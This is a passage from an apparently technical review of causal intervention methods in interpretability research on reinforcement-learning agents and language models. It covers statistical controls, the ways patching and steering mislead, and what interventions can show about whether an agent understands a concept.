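An agent that draws its actions at random can behave differently in two runs even without an edit. A researcher can give both runs the same draws by starting the random number generator from the same value, called a seed. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a correct move from 0.9 to 0.8, and the agent moves correctly when its draw is below that probability. With shared draws, the outcome differs only when the draw falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. With separate draws, it differs 26% of the time, mostly by chance. The variance of the difference is 0.09 with shared draws and 0.25 with separate ones, so separate draws require almost three times as many trials for the same precision.

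Separate random draws add noise but no bias when a researcher averages over many episodes, but they are more misleading when used to explain a single recorded episode. Mahale's example has an irrelevant decision, then a search that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, then a tool call that copies the search result with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the search result and the tool call, and in the recorded run both are 1. If an analyst redraws the irrelevant decision and uses fresh random numbers for everything after it, the search becomes a new coin flip and the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. The irrelevant decision then appears to have an effect of −0.5, the same as the search. If the analyst reuses the original random numbers, its effect is zero.

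A decision can matter even if its effect is zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the search result, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the search returns. The search has a direct effect when the tool call is held fixed, but its effect through the tool call cancels the direct effect exactly.

Shared seeds help only if the program uses the random draws in the same way in both runs. If the agent and the environment draw from one sequence, a single extra draw shifts all the later ones, so each needs its own sequence, with random numbers assigned to each time step in advance. The order in which the program lists the actions matters too. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "up" and "right" from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. If the program always lists "up" first, the same draw gives a different action 2% of the time. If it lists the likelier action first, the action changes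 every time.

Always taking the likeliest action removes this randomness, but it also changes the policy under study.

### Counting independent levels

The 200 Sokoban levels in each test set of Bush and colleagues came from 25 designs in eight orientations. If an edit works on one version of a design, it will probably work on others too, so the 200 results carry less information than 200 unrelated levels would. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect,

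1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions per design and ρ is the correlation between results within a design. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 200 levels are worth about 200/4.5 = 44 independent ones. For a success rate near 80%, the standard error is then 6.0 percentage points instead of 2.8. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. If all versions of a design always gave the same result, there would be 25 independent levels.

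The margins that Bush and colleagues report are standard deviations across five trained or random probes, so they show how much the success rate depends on the probe, not on the choice of levels. A researcher can account for the choice of levels by averaging the success rate over the eight versions of each design and calculating the standard error from the 25 averages.

Steps within an episode are related in the same way, so 10,000 moves from 200 episodes are not 10,000 independent tests. If a researcher trains a probe on some steps of an episode and tests it on others, the probe may score well by recognising the episode. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* avoids this by keeping all the steps of an episode on the same side of the split.

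Results from one network support a claim only about that network, however many levels they cover. To make a claim about agents trained in a certain way, the researcher must repeat the experiment on several networks trained from different random starting weights.

### A protocol for testing an edit

1. Choose the edit's location, strength and duration on one set of levels, and write down the predicted action and the main measure. Test on new designs, not new rotations of the old ones.
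2. Replay recorded states with and without the edit to estimate the direct effect. For a recurrent agent, restore the recorded memory as well. Report states with a real choice separately.
3. Run complete episodes with and without the edit from the same starting states and with the same random seeds.
4. Repeat both tests with several random edits of the same size, at the same squares and for the same number of steps.
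5. Calculate the uncertainty across designs or episodes, not across single steps.
6. Repeat everything on several independently trained networks and report each result.

The replay and the full episodes complement each other. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot policies, accepts a feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect when the researchers inject activations and when the robot carries out the task. This rule excludes features that have an effect only on recordings. It may also reject a genuine mechanism whose effect the agent corrects by replanning. If the tests disagree, the steps in between are therefore worth examining.

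### Learning a causal model of whole episodes

All these tests begin with a hypothesis about what to change. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead start from the outcome and search for the behaviour that most influences it. They add a small random shift to each action before the environment receives it and record how the total reward changes.

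Their method reduces each episode to two numbers, the total reward Y and a single cause Z. It learns a function τ that calculates Z from all the states and actions, and a function ω that converts shifts in the actions into a shift in Z. In the simplified model, Y is a linear function of Z plus noise. Training adjusts the functions until shifting Z in this model by the amount ω gives results in approximately the same distribution of Y and Z as shifting the real actions, running the episodes and applying τ. τ adds up a separate contribution from each variable at each time step, so researchers can plot it as a heat map showing which values go with high or low reward.

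Kekić and colleagues tested the method on policies that swing a pendulum upright. For each policy, they used 100,000 sets of shifts with 100 episodes each, and chose a shift size at which performance just began to fall. They shifted the actions in the first 75 of 200 steps and measured the reward from the remaining steps. The heat map for policy A suggested that it did better when it swung clockwise from the right than anticlockwise from the left, although the task is symmetrical. The slides for their ICLR presentation, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026), give average rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left. This comparison is fair because the starting angle is random. Policy B often let the pendulum tip over in one direction, and ω correctly indicated that more torque the other way would help. Both policies came from the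 same training algorithm with its default settings, which illustrates why a study needs more than one training seed.

In a simulation of robot table tennis, the method showed that the arm sometimes swung forward too early. It also indicated that balls were harder to return if they bounced near the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table, which was consistent with the positions of 400 missed balls.

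The method identifies which behaviour affects the reward, but not which activations produce that behaviour, because the researchers perturb only actions. Finding the cause of the clockwise preference inside the network would require patching or ablation. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact simplified model is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, for one class of causal systems. They suspect that uniqueness can fail when the shifts cover only a limited range. Their experiments use continuous actions and a few measured variables. They suggest that discrete actions would require perturbing the numbers from which the policy draws its action, and that images would need further processing.

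### Statistical guarantees for intervention results

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses the uncertainty in a reported intervention score. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over both distributions. For n independent trials, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the observed average is within

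√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the target. With 200 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.6 percentage points.

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when they look convincing, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 200 trials to 19 points. A more elaborate version needs fewer trials when scores vary little. In a test on 13 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, it took 102 trials to establish that restoring the heads recovered at least 90% of a behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

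The declared distribution of interventions can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee compressed one layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and exchanged activations between images in both versions. One compressed network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being exchanged, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. For an agent, a study would also have to declare the starting states and the steps at which the edit applies.

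Testing many components requires a further correction. If a researcher tests 96 channels that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about five will appear to matter. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of components. To compare two explanations, the researcher should test both on the same inputs and interventions and analyse the differences between their scores, which usually vary less than the scores themselves.

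Asiaee tested the method on image classification and language, not on reinforcement-learning agents. Solving a level already gives a score of 0 or 1, but total reward would need to be rescaled or limited. The trials must also be independent, so related levels would have to count as one trial. With 25 level designs, Hoeffding's margin is 27 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 60%. The margin also assumes that the designs are drawn at random from a larger population, which handcrafted levels are not. The guarantee covers only the average score, so a precise estimate can still come from an intervention that changes behaviour for the wrong reason.

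## How interventions mislead and the controls that catch it

Even without statistical errors, a clear effect can have a different cause from the one the researcher proposed. An edit may turn an agent left because it supplied the information named in the hypothesis, or because it pushed the network into a state that never arises in play and happens to favour "left". An edit that doesn't change the agent's behaviour is just as ambiguous, since the network may hold a second copy of the information or the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction.

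### Activations the network never produces

Suppose the toy policy has a third unit, h3, which stays between 0 and 1 in play:

P(left) = σ(4·h1 − 2 + 4·max(0, h3 − 1)).

The last term is zero on every ordinary input, so h3 plays no part in the agent's choices. But if a researcher sets h3 to 3 when the goal is on the right, P(left) rises from 0.12 to 0.998. The edit reliably controls the agent, but a researcher who concluded that the agent normally uses h3 would be wrong. To catch this mistake, researchers should plot the effect against the strength of the edit and mark the range of recorded values. An effect that begins only outside that range is a warning sign. The single-channel edit of the maze mouse may have the same problem, because it set the channel to about nine times its normal value. The problem is less likely with the patches that Mini and colleagues used, because they came from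 real mazes.

Patching can combine ordinary values into a pattern that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of two activations that always lie within a circle. If the radius is 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into a run at (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exhaustive patching produces activations outside the set that occurs naturally, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods on language models, and each produced activations that differed from ordinary ones by more than ordinary ones differ from each other.

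Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations h by weights W, adding any v with Wv = 0 leaves the result the same. A departure is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. It can also change what the network would do in situations outside the experiment, which the researcher won't notice. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. If editing h3 makes the toy agent turn left, the researcher can correctly claim that the edit controls the agent, but not that the agent normally decides this way.

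For methods that train a direction on the results of interventions, they also propose adding a term to the training loss that penalises edited activations for straying from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence between edited and natural activations without making the interventions less accurate. They regard it as a first step.

### Damage that looks like control

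An edit can also produce the predicted action by damaging the agent, as the random vectors that sent the Sokoban agent down the longer route probably did. General damage usually affects other behaviour too, so the researcher should check abilities that the edit should leave intact if the hypothesis is right. For example, if an edit changes where the mouse believes the cheese is, the mouse should still avoid walls and take short routes.

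The usual control is a random edit of the same size, but this can be too lenient because trained networks are often much more sensitive to directions that occur in their own activations than to random ones. An edit along another meaningful direction, such as one computed for a different concept, is a stricter test of whether the effect depends on the particular concept being edited.

### The agent with several goals

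A 2026 study of Heist, another Procgen game, shows that two successful interventions can provide very different evidence about the same hypothesis. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening locks along the way, before it can reach a gem. The maze network had channels that tracked the mouse's single target. In the Heist network, one set of channels responded to all four targets (the three keys and the gem), but at different activation levels. The researchers therefore suspected that the activation level determines which target the agent pursues.

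The test used a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one target in each arm. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still find its way around. At extreme offsets, it more often collected nothing.

The researchers' explanation is that strongly negative activations mark places the agent has yet to visit, and that these fade as it collects the targets. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green one is next. Subtracting a constant should then imitate an early stage and send the agent to the blue key, but an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key first in 52% of runs. In an earlier layer, a small positive offset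 also favoured the red key. The researchers say it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which target.

In another experiment, the researchers set the activations to zero in the regions corresponding to three of the maze's four arms. The agent could still walk anywhere in the unchanged maze, but it went to the remaining arm every time. When the researchers moved the targets, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever those arms contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

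In tests that set one position in one channel to a range of values, many of the edits attracted the agent, but most of those worked only with values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal values.

Zeroing the regions provides the strongest evidence of the three interventions. Zero lies within the normal range of these activations, and the hypothesis determined in advance where to intervene and what the agent should do. The researchers found the successful offsets by trying many values, and the negative ones contradict the explanation. The single-channel edits show what the weights can respond to, which may be largely unrelated to what happens in play.

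The zeroing result still supports only part of the explanation. An agent that loses whatever draws it to three of four places will go to the fourth under almost any theory of how the network marks them. Zeroing a whole region may also create an unnatural activation pattern. A more specific test would copy the activations for an arm that contains a key into the same arm of a maze where that arm is empty. If the agent walked into the empty arm, those activations would be enough to make a place a target. The findings also come mostly from one checkpoint of one small network.

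### Does steering recreate a natural state?

The Heist offsets raise the question of whether successful steering puts the network into a state it uses without intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this in language models, beginning with a case where steering did.

Researchers trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed this bit in the activations at one written state and left the text as it was. The model then applied the next move to the edited value, as it should if it uses that value as its state, in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the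 upcoming move, the next state changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the edit merely favoured a particular answer.

The researchers then examined ordinary steering vectors, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate English into Spanish. They added each vector to prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. As a reference, they copied the activations from a correct prompt into the chosen layer and every later layer, at the last position. The table gives each effect as a share of the reference effect.

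| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activations | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |

At its working strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. In Llama, other directions of the same size had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions did at least as well as the real vector, at 61% to 67%, while a random direction reached only 17.5%. Anyone who compared the vector only with the random direction in Qwen would have wrongly concluded that the vector's content mattered.

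The failure of the copied activations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later layers could still draw on the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The model may therefore hold the task in several places at once. The size of the vectors that worked is stronger evidence, since an edit 77 times larger than the natural change can't be restoring that change at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so their results don't show how common this is.

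Researchers could adapt the changed-move test to game-playing agents. They would edit the mouse's activations to represent the cheese in another part of the maze, then move a wall so that the route there starts in a different direction. If the mouse took the new route, later layers would be using the edit as a location, whereas if it set off in the old direction, the edit would only have made that move more likely.

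### The subspace illusion

Patching along a single direction can mislead even when the patched values come from real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units, called a, b and c here. For an input x, the activations are (a, b, c) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2b + c, which equals x. Unit a follows the input but does not affect the output, and b could affect the output but is always zero, so only c carries the input to the output.

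A base input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Their projections onto v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so patching the base along v adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But c still has its old value. The output changed because the difference in a, which has no effect of its own, caused the patch to switch on b.

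The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small when it completes a sentence with the correct name. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as desired. They searched in a side layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The side layer has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect its output. The table shows how much of the model's logit preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed.

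| What the patch replaced | Side layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

If the side layer normally carried the information, patching the whole layer should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction. Instead, patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches give consistent results.

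Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that these are facts about how networks spread information across units, not illusions. They apply the test in the table's second row to the small network's unit c, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful direction. The component of c's direction, (0, 0, 1), along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that component alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test rejects c as well.

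The objection is sound for the small network, although the figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which is better than the result for c. If the researcher first rescales the remaining part to length 1, as an ordinary patch requires, both directions give an output of 5 and pass. With a single output, only one direction affects the result, so the test can't distinguish the candidates with or without rescaling. Distance from natural activations doesn't identify the illusory direction either. Patching c produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 units from the nearest natural activation, while the illusory patch produces an activation only 2.4 units away. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

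The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about what counts as an effect. The direction in the side layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50% on the logit measure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that removing nearly half of the preference with one direction is a substantial effect, because several components usually share such a task. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly criticise this, since such a direction may have learned only to return one answer. The experiment on names did test on new names and sentences.

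The most persuasive evidence for the warning comes from another control, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the side layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there with an even stronger effect. Since the search succeeds with random weights, its success in a trained layer can't show that training put the information there. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a researcher who wants to locate a concept should also patch the whole component and repeat the search with random weights.

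The risk is greatest where a wide layer feeds a narrow one. In the cooperating agents that Cao studied, 2,016 recurrent activations feed a layer of 256 units, so at least 1,760 dimensions can't affect the current action through that layer.

### Copies that hide each other

Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes an important component look useless. Consider again the policy in which either unit can trigger a left move,

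P(left) = σ(4·max(h1, h2) − 2),

with the goal on the left, so that both units equal 1.

| Units set to 0 | Larger remaining value | P(left) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.88 |
| h1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 0.12 |

Only removing both units shows that they matter. But testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since even the 96 channels of the Sokoban network form 4,560 pairs and far more groups of three or more. It is more practical to remove all the candidates at once and then restore them one by one. In the table, restoring either unit brings P(left) back to 0.88.

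### Later layers that make up the loss

Sometimes a later component changes its output after an ablation and offsets part of the damage. *The Hydra Effect* reports this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 logits might lower the output by only 0.6. The model had been trained without dropout, to which some researchers had attributed such compensation.

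A researcher can measure a component's direct effect by ablating it while holding all later components at their values from the ordinary run. The difference between this direct effect and the total effect is how much the later components changed the result.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this supposed repair is the loss of existing opposition rather than a response to damage. In their account, a later component opposes the earlier one all the time, and stops when there is nothing left to oppose. To see why an ordinary ablation can't distinguish these explanations, suppose the earlier component contributes 2 logits, and the later one is either a backup or a counterweight.

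| Later component | Ordinary output | Output after ablation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Counterweight | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |

The fall is the same in both cases, but the counterweight is active in the ordinary run and the backup is idle. After the ablation, the agent keeps most of the ability if it has a backup and loses all of it if it has a counterweight.

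Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activations gradually. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ the second activation minus the first. Setting the neuron to v then amounts to a dose of

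λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose is 1 at the neuron's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component should stay flat and then rise if the component switches on only after a loss, but change steadily with the dose if it responds all the time. Of 81 later components, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

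This is good evidence for standing opposition in these models, but the researchers tested only components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. All four models did the same task, and the lines held only within the natural range of doses. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may be genuine backups.

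The formula also shows that common ablations differ greatly in strength. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its opposite, then m = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 and moves the activation 1.5 times as far as swapping in the value from the opposite statement. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, the same ablation gives a dose of −20. A researcher studying an agent could do the same with pairs of mazes, moving the activations step by step from one maze's values to the other's.

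### Null results from a bad edit

An edit can also fail because it is too weak or because the policy does not respond to the direction it uses, which sometimes happens with directions found by least-squares probes. Patching the whole layer from a suitable counterfactual run is a useful positive control for both faults. If this patch also has no effect, the information may reach the action by another route.

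### When several explanations fit

Suppose an intervention passes every control so far. It may still fit more than one account of the mechanism. The redundant policy is a simple case, because

max(h1, h2) = h1 + max(0, h2 − h1) = h2 + max(0, h1 − h2).

The middle expression suggests that h1 determines the output and that h2 contributes only if h1 is lower. The last one reverses their roles. All three expressions are equal for every pair of values, so no intervention on h1 and h2 can show which is right. The researcher would have to look at the units that combine h1 and h2.

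Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network, and both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, the test used in causal abstraction.

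As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

XOR has only four inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. The standard for the 85 sub-networks was also weak, because each had to work with everything else removed but did not have to be what the full network uses. The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed tests on the full network. A Sokoban agent has to handle many more situations, which should rule out many alternative explanations, but nobody can list the ones that remain.

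In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if causal abstraction allows any function to map activations to an algorithm's variables, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be matched perfectly to every algorithm. A perfect match is then no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Expressive probes have a similar problem, because they can compute a concept themselves. Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but a network may encode some variables non-linearly. Once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complex they can be.

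One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it allows prediction and control. Someone who only wants to steer the maze mouse can accept any of several equivalent explanations. For those who want a single mechanism, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

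Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish and claim only what those explanations have in common. The precision needed depends on the purpose. Steering may only require identifying a group of dimensions that together represent a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from related knowledge.

This is a sensible standard for agents, and it suggests how to choose the next experiment. If two accounts fit all the results so far, the researcher should look for an intervention on which their predictions differ. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Sokoban when they cut the connections between two direction channels.

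### Failures, signs and controls

Several of these failures can occur in one experiment, and no single control catches them all.

| Failure | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Off-distribution activations | The effect appears only outside the normal range | Plot effect against strength and use values from real runs |
| General damage | Unrelated abilities suffer too | Test those abilities and compare edits of equal size along other meaningful directions |
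| Artificial steering state | The edit works only at many times the natural difference | Rescale it to natural size, then change the situation and see whether the response changes to match |
| Subspace illusion | One direction works but the whole component does not | Patch the whole component and repeat the search with random weights |
| Redundant copies | No single removal has an effect | Remove all candidates, then restore them one by one |
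| Backup or counterweight | The total effect is much smaller than the direct effect | Hold later components fixed and vary the ablation gradually |
| Wrong direction or strength | The edit fails but a whole-layer patch works | Try other directions and a range of strengths |
| Non-unique explanation | Different accounts pass the same tests | Limit the permitted maps in advance and test where the accounts disagree |

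## What an intervention can show about understanding a concept

The claim that an agent understands a concept can be meant in at least five senses, and an experiment that supports it in one sense may be irrelevant to the others. For example, if an edit to the maze network's cheese channels passes every control and sends the mouse to the marked square, the result may support the claim that the agent understands where the cheese is, but only in some of these senses.

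### Five claims in one sentence

| Claim | Test | Positive result in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| C is decodable | A probe, with baselines | The probe reads the cheese's position from the activations |
| The activations that carry C influence the action | Ablation or patching, with controls of equal size | The mouse acts differently when they change |
| Changing them changes behaviour as C's meaning predicts | An edit or patch, with the predicted action written down first | The mouse sets off for the square the edit marks |
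| This also holds in new situations and for different decisions | The same edit in unfamiliar mazes, measured on several outputs | The value estimate also changes to match the new distance |
| The agent can be wrong about C and act on the error | Correct the representation in cases where the agent fails | A mouse heading for an empty square turns towards the real cheese |

A representation of a concept is causally used only if editing it changes the agent's behaviour in the way the concept's meaning predicts. The claim that a concept can be decoded from the agent's internal state is much weaker. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the least restrictive notion of representation, under which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The cooperating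 agents that Cao studied represented their partner's corridor at least in this sense, but editing that representation hardly changed what they did.

Patching the cheese channels changed the maze mouse's moves, though often not in the direction that would lead to the new cheese position. In Sokoban, editing the agent's planned direction for a box usually made it push the box that way. Bush and colleagues also decoded sensible plans in levels unlike any in training, including some with extra boxes and targets and some with no agent on the board. These examples show that the representation persists in new situations, but not that it still controls behaviour there, which can't be tested in levels without an agent.

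A network that satisfies the weaker claims may not satisfy the stronger ones. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turned criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor into tests for neural networks. The networks met several of the criteria but failed those about causality.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a set of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

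A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, the researcher makes the activations less informative about the property while leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. Before the intervention, it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should move towards 50% each. A switch to "was" would not be evidence that the model had used that information. Likewise, if a researcher removes information about the cheese's position from the activations while the mouse is at a fork, the mouse should become less certain which branch to take. If it stands still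 instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

To check that an intervention leaves other properties unchanged, Harding proposes training probes for those properties and requiring that the probes' predictions stay roughly the same. In the maze, the properties would include the positions of the walls and the mouse. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so the researcher has to choose the ones that feature in plausible rival explanations. The researcher can also compare the intervention's side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

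The test for misrepresentation starts from cases where the system fails, whereas the test for use starts from cases where it succeeds. The researcher changes the activations so that probes decode the property's true value. If the output then improves as expected, misrepresentation explains the failure. Patching is poorly suited to this test because it copies whatever the network represented in another run, which may itself be wrong. Harding points out that supposing a component had represented the property correctly is different from supposing it had represented what it did in another case.

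Tucker and colleagues came close to this test when they wrote the true state of the road into the activations of an agent driving a simulated car. The test suits concepts about the world, such as the position of traffic or cheese, better than it suits plans. The correct label for a square in a Sokoban plan depends on what the agent later does, so although the agent can plan badly or abandon its plan, no independent fact makes the plan false.

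*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of Harding's account. Because Harding defines representation relative to a task, a finding about one task does not show whether the system represents the property in general. This is a problem for claims about understanding, which usually imply that the agent could use the concept for more than one purpose. The paper also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves. A system can represent something correctly and still fail because of what it does next.

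The test for misrepresentation also does not easily distinguish a false belief from a bad command. Setting channel 121 of the maze network to zero helped the mouse reach cheese in the bottom-right corner, but the edit would have helped whether it corrected a false belief that the cheese was up or cancelled a command to go up. Making the same edit after moving a wall, as in the changed-move test, could distinguish the two.

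*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that almost implements a known circuit. For example, one step of the circuit might check whether two inputs are the same. If the network treats two different inputs as the same and gives a wrong answer, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them. An imperfect interchange score may therefore arise because the network follows the proposed procedure but makes mistakes, or because it follows another procedure. The first explanation is more credible if the mismatches also explain the network's errors in ordinary operation.

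### Strict and deflationary views

Many philosophers think that having a concept takes more than representing something and using that representation. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines them as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. Sorting things into categories is not enough. For example, English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having a representation of "r" that they can use in deliberate thinking. On this view, no experiment on the maze network could show that the mouse has the concept of cheese, because the experiments give no reason to think that the mouse deliberates consciously about anything.

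Recombination is easier to test. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in 1982, which holds that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for other things b. For example, someone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep must be able to think that the cat is asleep.

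In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint's strength depends on what counts as an ability, what counts as having a thought, and how many combinations the thinker must manage. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only approximates. Clapp and Duhau point out that weaker versions are more plausible but have fewer interesting consequences. *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weaker version over the strong one.

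A weak version gives researchers something to measure in an agent. If the mouse can represent cheese on one square, it should be able to represent cheese on others, though it need not do anything sensible with cheese inside a wall. Mini and colleagues tested this by targeting every open square in turn. Success across squares is not strong evidence, however, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. It would be more informative to test whether the agent can combine cheese with something other than a location, or whether it uses the cheese information for a second purpose. An agent whose training only rewarded approaching cheese offers few opportunities for such tests, but its critic provides one. If a single edit both sent the mouse toward the targeted square and made the value estimate vary with the distance to it, two different computations would be using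 the same information.

On the deflationary view, understanding a concept requires no special kind of inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which concepts are abilities. Having the concept of a cat, for example, might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Researchers who study animals often use "concept" in a similarly undemanding way, to ask whether behaviour generalises across a category. If understanding is a set of abilities, an agent can have some of them without the rest, so the practical question is which ones it has.

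This view makes the claims testable, but each claim must still specify the range of situations it covers. The mouse that always found cheese in the top-right corner could reach cheese there but not elsewhere. An intervention can help predict where an ability will fail, which a list of past successes cannot do. The strict view is also partly right, because a system that can recombine its representations should cope with situations that differ widely from its training, while one with a separate routine for each situation should not.

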